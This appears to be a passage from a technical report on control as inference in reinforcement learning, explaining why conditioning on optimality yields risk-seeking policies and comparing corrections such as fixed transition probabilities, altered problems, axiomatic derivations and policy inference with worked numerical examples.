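| Limit | 0 | 1 |

The two columns move in opposite directions because the safe action is worth 2, while the gamble's certainty equivalent is −5.06 at β = 0.1 and 2.40 at β = 0.3. The fully risk-seeking optimum is therefore the safe action at β = 0.1 and the gamble at β = 0.3. At β = 0.1, the agent that conditions once gambles a third of the time, mainly because it starts by giving both actions equal probability. Repeating the conditioning raises its average reward from −1.30 to 2. At β = 0.3, repeating it lowers the average from −3.30 to −8.

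It is hard to identify risk-seeking from behaviour alone, because an agent that occasionally takes a bad gamble may be overestimating its value or may just be staying close to a reference policy that includes it. Repeated conditioning removes the second explanation.

### Two ways to match the same target

Everything so far used one distribution over trajectories, the one that results from conditioning on optimality:

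p\*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Z

With random transitions, the agent usually can't reproduce p\*, so it has to choose the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to p\*. But KL divergence is not symmetric, so "closest" has two meanings. Bhole and colleagues credit Neumann (2011) with noticing that the two meanings lead to different policies.

The I-projection minimises KL(p_π‖p\*), which averages over the runs the agent would actually have. The real transition probabilities cancel, which leaves

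KL(p_π‖p\*) = log Z − β { E_π[R] − (1/β) E_π[Σₜ KL(π‖π₀)] }

The braces contain the entropy-regularised objective from the start of the report. Minimising this divergence therefore gives the soft Bellman equation.

The M-projection minimises KL(p\*‖p_π), which averages over the target's lucky runs. The only part that depends on the policy is

−E_{p\*}[ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

To minimise it, the agent copies how often each action occurs in each state among the runs in p\*. According to Bhole and colleagues, Lefebvre (2024) showed that this is the policy we get by conditioning on optimality. The average excludes the agent's own losing runs.

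The difference is large for the 10/−10 gamble at β = 1. Compare the policy that gambles 99.7% of the time with one that gambles 0.3% of the time:

| | Gambles 99.7% of the time | Gambles 0.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p_π‖p\*), I-projection | 15.6 | 5.7 |
| KL(p\*‖p_π), M-projection | 2.3 | 8.0 |

The frequent gambler loses in about nine runs out of ten, while the target gives losing runs a probability of about two in a hundred million. The I-projection gives this mismatch a large weight because it averages over the gambler's runs. The M-projection averages over the target's runs, so losing runs have almost no weight. Its divergence comes mainly from winning runs, which are ten times rarer for the gambler than in the target, and this adds log 10, or about 2.3.

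Repeating either projection, with the latest policy as the new reference policy each time, removes the pull towards the original reference policy. According to Bhole and colleagues, Rawlik and colleagues proved that the repeated I-projection converges to the policy with the highest expected return, and Lefebvre proved that the repeated M-projection converges to the risk-seeking optimum. So the target distribution does not by itself make an agent seek risk, because the direction in which the agent measures its distance from the target also matters.

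Bhole and colleagues call KL(p_π‖p\*) the forward divergence, but Eysenbach and Levine call it the reverse divergence, which is the usual name in machine learning.

### What discounting changes

All of these results add up rewards without discounting. For ordinary expected return, this loses no generality, because a discount has the same effect as a fixed chance of the run ending at each step. The equivalence fails for exponential utility. With γ = ½, a certain reward of 4 on the next step has a discounted value of 2. If an even chance that the run ends first replaces the discount, the reward becomes the same gamble as the ferry, which is worth 3.33 at β = 1.

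A common shortcut is to put the discount factor into the optimistic backup:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

The discounted backup maximises a recursive objective that depends on when uncertainty is resolved, not the exponential utility of the discounted return. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the agent gets 16 or nothing two steps from now, with γ = ½ and β = 1. The discounted return is 4 or 0, so its certainty equivalent under exponential utility is 3.33. The discounted backup gives 3.65 if the coin is tossed during the first step and 3.83 if it is tossed during the second, although the returns and their probabilities are the same.

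Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, trace the problem to the effect of scaling. Multiplying a gamble by c multiplies its certainty equivalent by c only if we also replace β with cβ in the calculation. Discounting scales down later rewards, so the coefficient has to shrink with them. At step t it must be βₜ = βγᵗ, and the correct recursion is

Qₜ(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ/βₜ₊₁) log E[exp(βₜ₊₁Vₜ₊₁(s′))]

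Hau and colleagues derive this for risk-averse agents. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner prove an equivalent recursion for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (2026). In the coin example, the recursion gives 3.33 no matter when the coin lands.

The best action can change over time because βₜ does. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example with β = −1 and γ = ½, in which the agent chooses between two gambles on every other step. One pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. The more cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Under the recursive objective, the agent always takes the cautious gamble. To maximise the certainty equivalent of the discounted return, it should take the cautious gamble once and the other gamble from then on, because the cautious gamble is better only while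 βₜ is below −0.456, and βₜ is −1, −¼, −¹⁄₁₆ and so on at the steps where the agent chooses.

A risk-seeking agent can change its mind in the same way. If it is offered the 10/−10 gamble or a safe 2 at every step, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted optimistic backup makes it gamble forever. But to maximise the exponential utility of its discounted return, it should gamble 12 times and then take the safe 2, because βₜ has by then fallen below the threshold of 0.284. If it restarted the calculation at that point with β = 1, it would begin gambling again.

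Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that stops switching after some fixed number of steps. If β is close enough to zero, there is one that never switches.

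## How does holding the transition probabilities fixed remove the effect?

Conditioning on a good outcome changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, but the agent controls only its actions. Levine's correction therefore uses the I-projection from the previous section to find the trajectory distribution closest to p\* among those that keep the environment's true transition probabilities.

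Holding the transition probabilities fixed is an example of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to use with the nearest member of a more convenient family. Here the choice of family removes the risk-seeking behaviour, because every member has the same transition probabilities.

### The derivation

Every member of the family has the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

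where p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state. Both p(s₁) and P are the environment's real probabilities, so the policy π is the only factor left to choose. The starting state needs the same treatment as the transitions because a run that went well probably began somewhere favourable, and the agent has no say in that either.

The quantity to bound is log Z, which equals the log-probability that every step was optimal, apart from a constant that depends on how we shifted the rewards. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(τ):

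log Z = log Σ p₀(τ) exp(βR(τ)) = log E_q[ p₀(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / q(τ) ]

The logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). This gives the variational lower bound:

log Z ≥ E_q[ βR(τ) + log p₀(τ) − log q(τ) ]

Now write out the two log-probabilities:

log p₀(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ log π₀(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

log q(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

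The starting-state terms match, and so do the transition terms. They cancel, and dividing by β leaves

(1/β) log Z ≥ E_π[R] − (1/β) E_π[Σₜ KL(π‖π₀)]

The right-hand side is the entropy-regularised objective. With a uniform reference policy, it is expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the actions, minus a constant.

If q could use some other transition probabilities P′, the transition terms would not cancel but would leave a penalty of (1/β) KL(P′‖P). The agent could again accept that penalty and plan as if favourable transitions were more likely than they are. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes the uncorrected calculation as assuming that the next states will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Setting P′ equal to P makes the penalty zero and prevents the agent from planning with overly favourable transition probabilities.

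The cancellation also lets an agent estimate the objective without knowing P. Because P now affects the objective only through which runs occur, the agent can make the estimate by acting and recording its rewards. Levine points out that the leftover log P terms make the uncorrected objective hard to optimise in this way.

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, published a version of this construction eight years before Levine. They first search only among deterministic policies. With k actions at every step and a uniform reference policy, every deterministic policy incurs the same penalty of (1/β) log k per step, so only expected reward distinguishes them. For the 10/−10 gamble at β = 1, the bound is 1.31 for always playing safe and −8.69 for always gambling, a difference of 10, which equals the difference in average reward.

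They then allow random policies, repeat the I-projection as in the previous section, and prove that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next. At β = 0.3, the probability of gambling falls from 0.5 to 0.047 after one round and 0.002 after two. Under the previous section's repeated conditioning, it rose towards 1 at the same β.

### The average over next states returns

We can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. At that step the agent makes one decision with known rewards, so the one-step solution applies and the best score V(s) is the soft maximum of those rewards.

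One step earlier, an action brings its own reward and also leads to a next state s′, from which the best achievable score is V(s′). The objective is an average over real runs, in which s′ follows P. The action therefore contributes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

Replacing r with Q gives another one-step problem with the same solution. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equation.

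The optimistic backup averages Z(s′) over next states and then takes the log, while the soft Bellman equation takes the log first and then averages. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, write the soft Bellman equation in terms of exponentiated values, where it takes a weighted geometric mean over next states instead of the optimistic backup's weighted arithmetic mean. For the ferry at β = 1, the two outcomes have exponentiated values of 54.6 and 1. Their arithmetic mean is 27.8, whose log is 3.33. Their geometric mean is 7.39, whose log is 2, the ferry's true average.

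The table compares the two backups and the results they give for the 10/−10 gamble when the alternative is a safe reward of 2 and β = 1.

| | Shared partition function | Transition probabilities held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Next states | Q = r + (1/β) log Σ P exp(βV) | Q = r + Σ P V |
| Actions | V = (1/β) log Σ π₀ exp(βQ) | the same |
| Value of the gamble | 7.70 | −8 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.997 | 0.00005 |
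| Average reward the agent predicts | 9.97 | 2.00 |
| Average reward it receives | −7.97 | 2.00 |

The corrected agent also responds to the size of the loss. Changing the losing reward from −10 to −1,000 lowers the corrected valuation from −8 to −899 but has almost no effect on the optimistic one.

Rosas and colleagues write both columns as one recursion with two coefficients, an action β for the soft maximum over actions and a transition β for the averaging over next states. The shared partition function sets them equal, and the correction sets the transition β to zero. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues reach Levine's constraint through the same limit. Their objective divides the KL penalty for altering the transitions by a separate coefficient, so the penalty for any alteration goes to infinity as that coefficient goes to zero.

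### What the correction gives up

By the I-projection formula in the previous section, the two sides of the inequality in the derivation differ by exactly (1/β) KL(q‖p\*), where q is the corrected trajectory distribution and p\* is the exact posterior. *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) notes that the best policy reduces this difference to zero when transitions are deterministic. No policy can do so when random transitions lead to better or worse states.

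From a fixed starting state, KL(q‖p\*) is the sum of two parts. The first measures how far the agent's policy is from the policy that exact conditioning would give. The second is the expected sum of KL(P‖P\*) over the actions the agent takes, where P\* is the tilted version of the transition probabilities. For the courier at β = 1, (1/β) log Z is 2.73 and the best corrected score is 1.62, a gap of 1.11. About 0.97 of the gap arises because the ferry sails half the time in reality but 98% of the time in p\*. The other 0.14 arises because the agent takes the ferry 73% of the time, while the policy from exact conditioning takes it 91% of the time.

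The 10/−10 gamble has a larger gap, 5.70, for a different reason. The corrected agent almost never gambles, so it rarely encounters the tilted transitions. Nearly all of the gap comes from its policy, since under p\* the agent gambles 99.7% of the time.

The correction works because holding the transition probabilities fixed prevents a better fit to p\*. Letting them vary is the obvious way to enrich the family of distributions, but it would bring back the optimism as it closed the gap. The correction can look arbitrary from the point of view of inference because, in most uses of variational inference, a large gap means a poor approximation, and the usual response is to allow a richer family.

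Holding the transition probabilities fixed also removes a computational advantage. The uncorrected recursion is linear in Z, which is the average of exp(βR) over runs of the reference policy, so an agent can estimate Z by simulating many runs in parallel, with no backward pass. Bhole and colleagues show that these properties depend on the action β and transition β being equal.

The courier's problem shows why the shortcut fails after the correction. If the courier makes many coin-flip runs and averages exp(payment), the result approaches 15.26, whose log is the uncorrected 2.73. To get 1.62, the courier must average the payments for each crossing separately, which gives 1 and 2, before exponentiating. Exponentiating the payment from a single ferry run instead gives 54.6 or 1, which average to 27.8 rather than the correct 7.39. A longer problem needs an inner average at every step, and a sampling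 method that skips these averages reintroduces the flaw.

### Noisy rewards

Holding the transition probabilities fixed deals only with randomness that enters through the next state. Suppose the modeller describes the 10/−10 gamble as an action that always leads to the same end state, with the reward itself drawn at random. If the chance that a step counts as optimal depends on the drawn reward, averaging over the draws gives

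P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ,aₜ) ∝ E[exp(βr)]

This is the likelihood of an action with a guaranteed reward equal to the gamble's certainty equivalent, which is 7.70 at β = 1. The agent still gambles, even though its transition probabilities are exactly right.

*VariBASed* (2026) warns that noisy rewards used in this way make an agent seek out noise, and recommends that optimality depend only on the mean reward. A planner that weights simulated trajectories by exponentiated reward would therefore use the predicted mean reward at each step instead of a sampled one. Another option is to include the sampled reward in the next state, so that the correction also covers it.

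### Risk neutrality and safety

The corrected agent is no longer risk-seeking, but it is not risk-averse either. With a transition β of zero, it is indifferent between the 10/−10 gamble and a certain −8.

The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an action gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.9999 and −9,000 otherwise, and the alternative again gives a guaranteed reward of 2.

| Transition β | Value of the risky action |
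|---|---|
| 1 (shared partition function) | 3.00 |
| 0 (corrected) | 2.10 |
| −1 (risk-averse) | about −8,991 |

The optimistic agent ignores the disaster. The corrected agent subtracts the expected loss from the disaster, 0.90, and still prefers the risky action. It chooses that action 52% of the time at an action β of 1, 73% at 10 and 99.995% at 100. If it takes the action 10,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

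That is the right choice by expected reward if −9,000 reflects how bad the disaster is. A designer who thinks it is worse can increase the penalty. At −100,000, the risky action's mean drops to about −7 and the corrected agent avoids it. The optimistic agent would still value the action at 3.00, however large the penalty. The correction therefore makes penalties effective, but the agent's safety still depends on someone having foreseen the disaster and set a large enough penalty for it.

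The corrected agent also continues to take some bad gambles because it is still penalised for deviating from its reference policy. At β = 0.1, it takes the 10/−10 gamble 27% of the time.

### Errors in a learned transition model

The derivation sets the transition factors equal to the true ones. An agent that has learned its model from data can only set them equal to its estimates, which the correction does not improve. Suppose there are 100 different actions, each with the odds and rewards of the 10/−10 gamble, and the agent has seen each tried once. On average, ten of them won. A model fitted to the observed frequencies predicts that those ten always yield 10, so the corrected agent picks one of them almost every time and receives −8 on average. The agent is again planning on good luck, this time because those actions happened to win in its data.

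A more careful agent would keep a probability distribution over possible models, but it would then have to decide what to hold fixed. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) treats planning with one fixed average of the candidate models as a different decision problem from planning that allows for what the agent will learn along the way.

Suppose the courier believes that the ferry either sails every day or never sails, with equal probability. In the average model, the ferry has a 50% chance of sailing each day, independently of other days. A courier who plans two days with that model and ignores the entropy term takes the ferry twice, for an expected total of 4. A courier who expects to learn takes the ferry on the first day, then takes it again if it sailed and the bridge if it did not, for an expected total of 4.5. Neither courier counts on luck, but the first treats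 uncertainty about whether the ferry ever sails as new randomness each day.

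## Can the correction be derived rather than imposed?

The initial goal in control as inference is to find the policy that makes optimality most likely. That policy seeks risk, so the correction is to maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. Eysenbach and Levine object that if we have to maximise a lower bound to get sensible behaviour, likelihood was probably the wrong objective.

The objection is hard to dismiss. Statisticians usually maximise a lower bound because they can't compute the likelihood. Here the likelihood is easy to compute, and maximising it favours a different policy from maximising the bound. For the 10/−10 gamble at β = 1, the log-likelihood is 7.70 for always gambling and 2 for always playing safe, up to a shared constant. The bound for each policy is its average reward, which is −8 for gambling and 2 for playing safe. A good reply would give a reason for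 averaging over chance other than that it prevents bad gambles.

Eysenbach and Levine respond by dropping likelihood and looking for other problems that entropy-regularised policies solve. In one of them, an agent repeats a task until it succeeds, without learning from its failures. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar otherwise, and the agent looks in the left jar with probability x on every try. The expected number of tries is 0.8/x + 0.2/(1 − x), which is infinite for an agent that always looks left. It is lowest at x = ⅔, where it equals 1.8. This is the entropy-regularised policy at β = 1 if the reward for each jar is half the log of its probability. For longer problems, however, the proof assumes that some policy can produce each trajectory in proportion to the square root of its target probability. Usually no policy can do this when transitions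 are random, so the result does not explain why an agent should average over random transitions.

### Exact inference on an altered problem

In their follow-up paper, Arriojas and colleagues keep exact conditioning and change the problem instead. Conditioning on optimality multiplies each transition probability by exp(βV(s′)) and rescales. They therefore start from transition probabilities that are biased the opposite way, and add a compensating reward:

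P_b(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV(s′)) / C, where C = Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV(s′))

r_b(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) KL(P‖P_b)

Here V is the value function of the altered problem. When the agent conditions on optimality, the two exponentials cancel and the tilted transition probabilities equal the real ones. The bias alone would make risky actions look too poor, because it makes good outcomes rare. The extra reward makes up the difference exactly, as we can check by putting both changes into the optimistic backup:

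(1/β) log Σ P_b(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′)) = −(1/β) log C

(1/β) KL(P‖P_b) = Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + (1/β) log C

The terms in C cancel in the sum, which leaves r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), the soft Bellman equation.

For the courier at β = 1, the two problems compare as follows:

| | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ferry sails | 50% | 1.8% |
| Extra reward for taking the ferry | 0 | 1.325 |
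| Chance of sailing, given optimality | 98.2% | 50% |
| Value of the ferry, optimistic backup | 3.33 | 2 |
| (1/β) log Z | 2.73 | 1.62 |

The risk-averse courier at β = −1 planned with the same 1.8% chance. The altered problem is just pessimistic enough to cancel the agent's optimism. The last row now equals the best corrected score, so no gap remains between the log-likelihood and the entropy-regularised objective.

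The courier's final values are known in advance, but in a longer problem V and the biases depend on each other, so the algorithm has to iterate. It begins with no bias, solves the problem by exact inference, uses the resulting V to set new biases and rewards, and solves it again. It stops when the KL divergence between the real transition probabilities and the conditioned ones is below one millionth for every state and action.

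Each round needs an exact solution, and for this the algorithm uses a result from the Arriojas and colleagues paper on large deviations. Take a matrix with an entry for every move from one state–action pair to another:

π₀(a′|s′) P(s′|s,a) exp(βr(s,a))

If rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, each entry of the matrix is the probability that a run at (s,a) survives the step and moves to (s′,a′). The N-th power of the matrix gives the probabilities of surviving N steps. For large N, the probability of survival from (s,a) is close to ρᴺu(s,a), where ρ is the largest eigenvalue and u is its left eigenvector. The factor ρᴺ is the same for every starting pair, so only u affects the policy, which is proportional to π₀(a|s)u(s,a). The eigenvector is in effect the long-run Z(s,a) with a common factor removed, and computing it replaces the backward pass. The result requires that every state–action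 pair can eventually lead to every other and that the process does not move through them in a fixed cycle.

The main demonstration is a small maze beside a cliff, with wind in six squares. At each step in the wind, the agent has a 35% chance of being pushed left, a 35% chance of being pushed down and a 30% chance of not being pushed. The penalty is 1 for a step, 5 for a trap and 0 for the goal. After reaching a trap or the goal, the agent returns to the start. The experiment uses β = 50, so the optimistic agent's penalty for assuming that the wind won't push it on a given step is only (1/50) log(1/0.3), or 0.024. This is tiny compared with the penalty for a trap, so the optimistic agent fails to predict how often it will fall. With the biases in place, its expectations are realistic.

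Arriojas and colleagues used value and policy iteration to confirm their solution for a different maze, with randomly placed traps and winds. They also tested a version that learns from experience, without being given the transition probabilities. It learned from a single dataset collected by an agent acting at random in the windy maze. Its first policy was the optimistic one, but further rounds of bias removed the optimism and recovered the optimal policy. This version stores a separate value for each state and action, so it does not yet extend to large problems. There is also no proof that the rounds always converge.

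The method doesn't need V in advance, because it computes V by iteration. But the V it converges to is the soft Bellman value function, and the loop is a roundabout way to compute it. The algebra above shows that if each round applied the backup once instead of solving the altered problem completely, the loop would be ordinary soft value iteration.

The deeper difficulty is that nothing in the original probabilistic model suggests the altered problem, in which the ferry sails 1.8% of the time and boarding it earns a bonus of 1.325. Arriojas and colleagues choose those numbers so that the conditioned transition probabilities will equal the real ones, which is the constraint Levine imposed directly. This restates the correction exactly but doesn't answer Eysenbach and Levine's objection.

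The restatement is useful in its own right because the biases can steer the conditioned transitions to any target probabilities P̂ that the original transitions allow, if we replace P with P̂ in the formula for P_b and in the compensating reward. In one test, the agent lost the ability to move up, as a damaged robot might, and the method found a new policy that used the wind to reach the goal.

### Separating chance from choice

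Pitis does not start from likelihood at all. The derivation asks what a reasonable agent's preferences should look like.

Ordinary expected-utility theory conflicts with the soft Bellman equation. The theory values a random mixture at the average of its parts, so a courier who randomises between actions worth 1 and 2 should value the decision between 1 and 2. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the soft maximum is 2.313, more than either action is worth. Pitis resolves this by applying expected-utility theory only to lotteries in which the agent follows a fixed plan and the environment determines the outcome. A state where the agent still has a choice can then be worth more than a lottery with the same outcomes, because the agent could have done something else.

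| Applies to | Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Expected utility | The agent ranks lotteries by the average of some utility |
| Chance | Dynamic consistency | After the same action, the agent prefers the plan with the higher expected value from the next state |
| Choice | Independence, for the policy | The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values |
| Choice | Independence, for values | An action's probability depends only on the value lost by removing it |
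| Choice | Monotonicity | Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the state worse |

The two independence axioms are versions of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not change how an agent compares the other two. The theorem covers discounted problems with at least three actions. An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if, for some positive β, it follows the softmax policy and its values obey the soft Bellman equation.

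The proof derives the exponential from the way odds multiply. The odds of a against b, multiplied by the odds of b against c, must give the odds of a against c. So the function that turns value differences into odds must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The axiom for values then fixes the bonus. Removing an action with probability π(a) must lower the value by exactly −(1/β) log(1 − π(a)). The courier takes the bridge with probability 0.269 at β = 1, so removing the bridge should lower the value by 0.313, from 2.313 to the ferry's value of 2.

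Pitis calls independence for values a strong assumption on which much of the derivation depends. Without it, an agent could choose by softmax and still value each state at the value of its best action, with no bonus for having other actions available. The familiar independence axiom has problems too. Suppose a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy picks one of the paraphrases 91% of the time, only because there are more of them. The axioms also assume that having a choice is valuable in itself, without explaining why.

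They also do not quite give the KL-regularised form used here. With a uniform reference policy over the available actions, adding the bridge to a menu of only the ferry lowers the courier's value from 2 to 1.62, whereas in the theorem adding an option never makes a state worse. Pitis suggests a generalised independence axiom for the KL form, in which the odds also depend on the reference policy.

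The treatment of chance depends on a different assumption. The two chance axioms yield an ordinary average over next states only when the agent's later actions are already fixed. To reach the soft Bellman equation, Pitis has to assume that the agent also averages over next states in which it still has choices to make. This is very nearly the difference between the soft Bellman equation and the optimistic backup. The assumption is natural, since the environment picks the next state whether or not the agent has choices there, but it is still an assumption, as Pitis states.

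The axioms also do not rule out risk seeking. Expected-utility theory permits any utility function, including the risk-seeking agent's, exp(β × total reward). This utility is also dynamically consistent, because an action's reward multiplies the utility of everything after it by the same factor, exp(βr(s,a)). An agent with this utility could satisfy every axiom and prefer the 10/−10 gamble.

The axioms do exclude the way the shared partition function mixes chance and choice. With a uniform reference policy, that function makes the odds of choosing the gamble over the safe action equal to the ratio of their exponential utilities, which is 2,203 to 7.39 at β = 1. The policy axiom requires the odds to depend on the difference between the utilities. But the theorem leads to the usual soft Bellman agent only if the designer has written the rewards on a scale where a gamble is worth its average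 reward.

Even so, this is the best answer to Eysenbach and Levine's objection. It starts from their point that likelihood was the wrong goal and uses a different one, so there is no bound to explain away. The average over next states comes from a general view about how to value lotteries, which people held for reasons unrelated to the optimistic agent's mistakes.

### What type of inference is planning?

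A third line of work treats planning as a different kind of inference from the one that control as inference performs. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare four kinds. Marginal inference sums over all possibilities, as the shared partition function does. Maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory, with probabilities weighted by exponentiated reward. Marginal MAP inference finds the best fixed sequence of actions, summing over the states they might lead to. Planning, as they define it, finds the best policy, which can respond to each state as it arises.

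Two small problems show how these differ. One is the courier's. In the other, a coin lands in plain view, and the agent then calls heads or tails and earns 1 if the call is right. The table gives (1/β) times the log of each kind's sum or maximum, at β = 1:

| | Courier | Calling a visible coin |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, uniform reference policy | 2.73 | 0.62 |
| MAP | 3.31 | 0.31 |
| Marginal MAP | 3.33 | 0.62 |
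| Planning | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Highest expected return | 2.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that sees the coin land before choosing should earn 1 every time, and planning gives this value. Marginal MAP inference gives only 0.62 because it fixes the choice of heads or tails before the coin lands. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the planning value is at least as high as the marginal MAP value, which is at least as high as both the MAP value and the marginal value with a uniform reference policy. When the starting state is known and every transition is certain, the planning, marginal MAP and MAP values are equal because there are no random outcomes to react to.

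All four kinds of inference maximise the same expression over a distribution q on trajectories, apart from an entropy term. Marginal inference includes the entropy of actions given the current state and the entropy of next states given the action. Planning includes only the next-state entropy, and MAP inference includes neither. Planning is therefore no harder to write as an optimisation than the others, and approximation methods built for them also apply to planning.

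The courier's column is less encouraging, because planning gives the problem a value of 3.33 although no policy can average more than 2. This happens because Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues define planning, for any positive transition β, as finding the policy with the highest exponential utility. At β = 1, that policy takes the 10/−10 gamble every time. Letting the transition β go to zero makes planning risk-neutral, as in the previous section, and turns the optimisation into a standard linear program for maximising expected return.

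Marginal MAP inference is also risk-neutral in this limit, and it correctly values the courier's problem at 2. But it values the coin at ½ because its actions still can't respond to what has happened. The new definition of planning fixes this, but not the separate fault of assuming lucky outcomes. Correcting that fault still requires Levine's constraint, and the limit is another way of stating that constraint.

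The experiments mostly test the ability to react. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small problems with four time steps and varying amounts of randomness. Their method, value belief propagation, approximates planning by passing messages between the variables that make up the state. In the most random problems, it estimated values and chose actions better than the other kinds of inference, even when those were computed exactly. When there was little randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. The only reward in these problems was a 1 or a 0 at the end. With only two possible returns, exponential utility and expected return both rank policies by their chance of success, so a risk-seeking planner would not have been at a disadvantage.

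Another experiment clearly showed the difference between planning and marginal MAP. An agent had to be at a goal on the last of seven time steps, and the action needed to get there depended on its current location. It could turn down a dial to make any move more likely to lead to the goal, but doing so cut the reward from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited, and earned 1. SOGBOFA, a strong planner based on marginal MAP inference, used five actions to turn the dial all the way down and earned 0.33. It replanned at every step, but each plan assumed a fixed sequence of actions, so it didn't account for the benefit of waiting and then choosing an action based on its location. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

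On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, value belief propagation clearly outperformed SOGBOFA on the two sets with substantial randomness and was competitive on the four nearly deterministic ones. These runs used a transition β close to zero, so they test the risk-neutral version, but the planners it was compared with have weaknesses other than optimism.

Researchers have since adopted this definition of planning in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act both to reach preferred outcomes and to gain information. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) rewrites it in the theory's terms, as an entropy added to the quantity the agent minimises. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for seeking information. In three grid worlds, its full method did better than versions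 without the planning term or without the information terms. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) likewise describes the planning term as turning marginal inference into policy optimisation.

Nuijten and colleagues present the planning term as a remedy for optimistic inference and equate the result with maximising expected reward. That is true only if q already uses the real transition probabilities. If q can change them, the term penalises randomness in the agent's actions but does not correct its beliefs about the transition probabilities. On the 10/−10 gamble at β = 1, adding the term would raise the probability of gambling from 0.997 to 1.

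### Inferring a policy instead of a trajectory

Exact inference, real transition probabilities and risk neutrality are compatible if we infer the policy. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) sets β to 1 and gives each deterministic policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected return. Chance enters only through J, so we average over the environment's possible outcomes before taking the exponential. To act, the agent draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and follows it.

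For a single decision, this agrees with the soft Bellman equation. The courier's two policies have weights exp(1) and exp(2), which gives the ferry its usual probability of 0.731. The 10/−10 gamble has a weight of exp(−8), compared with exp(2) for the safe action, so the agent almost never takes it. Tolpin's example is a choice between two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Conditioning on optimality would instead average exp(1) and exp(0) for each action.

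This approach has no lower bound for Eysenbach and Levine to object to. But Tolpin defines the weights rather than deriving them by conditioning on an event. Tolpin exponentiates the expected return to preserve the usual objective, and someone who preferred the certainty equivalent could exponentiate that instead and get a risk-seeking posterior over policies. The modeller still chooses the order of averaging and exponentiating, though the choice is now explicit.

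The method also differs from the soft Bellman equation when the agent can return to a state. Suppose one action ends the run with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and half the time returns the agent to the same choice. Tolpin's agent takes the rewarding action with probability 0.73. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the soft Bellman agent takes it with probability 0.55, because coming back gives it another chance to randomise and collect the bonus. Under a policy drawn from the posterior, the agent makes the same choice on every visit, so it gains nothing by returning.

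Tolpin approximates the posterior by simulating ten runs at a time and favouring those with higher returns. If the runs' random outcomes are independent, this favours lucky runs as well as good policies. Tolpin therefore makes the runs share random outcomes, so that two runs that take the same action on the same visit to a state move to the same next state. Tolpin tested this on a slippery grid where the agent starts diagonally across from its goal, with a swamp directly above the start. The policy learned with shared outcomes mostly stepped down first, away from the swamp, while the one learned with independent outcomes often moved right instead, at the risk of slipping.

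## Which learning and planning algorithms show the effect?

Tolpin's agent favoured lucky runs when it compared independent simulations, although its objective was risk-neutral. Most practical algorithms also learn from sampled runs, so the equation behind an algorithm is not enough to determine whether it will be risk-seeking. That depends on whether the algorithm exponentiates, selects or conditions on sampled outcomes before it averages over next states, which would give lucky outcomes too much weight.

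We can test whether an algorithm shows the effect by replacing an action's random outcome with a certain outcome that has the same average, which is −8 for the 10/−10 gamble. With enough data, an algorithm that averages over outcomes before taking exponentials learns the same policy for both versions. An algorithm that shows the effect values the gamble above −8 and sometimes prefers it to the safe reward of 2. Exponentials over actions do not cause the effect as long as the action values are already averages over outcomes.

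### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning estimates Q(s,a) from experience, usually with a neural network. After each step, it moves its estimate towards the target

r(s,a) + V(s′)

where s′ is the next state that actually occurred and V(s′) is the soft maximum of the current estimates in that state. The update reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the target, and the number with the smallest average squared difference from a set of targets is their mean. Half of the ferry's targets are 4 and half are 0, so Q settles at 2, as in the soft Bellman equation.

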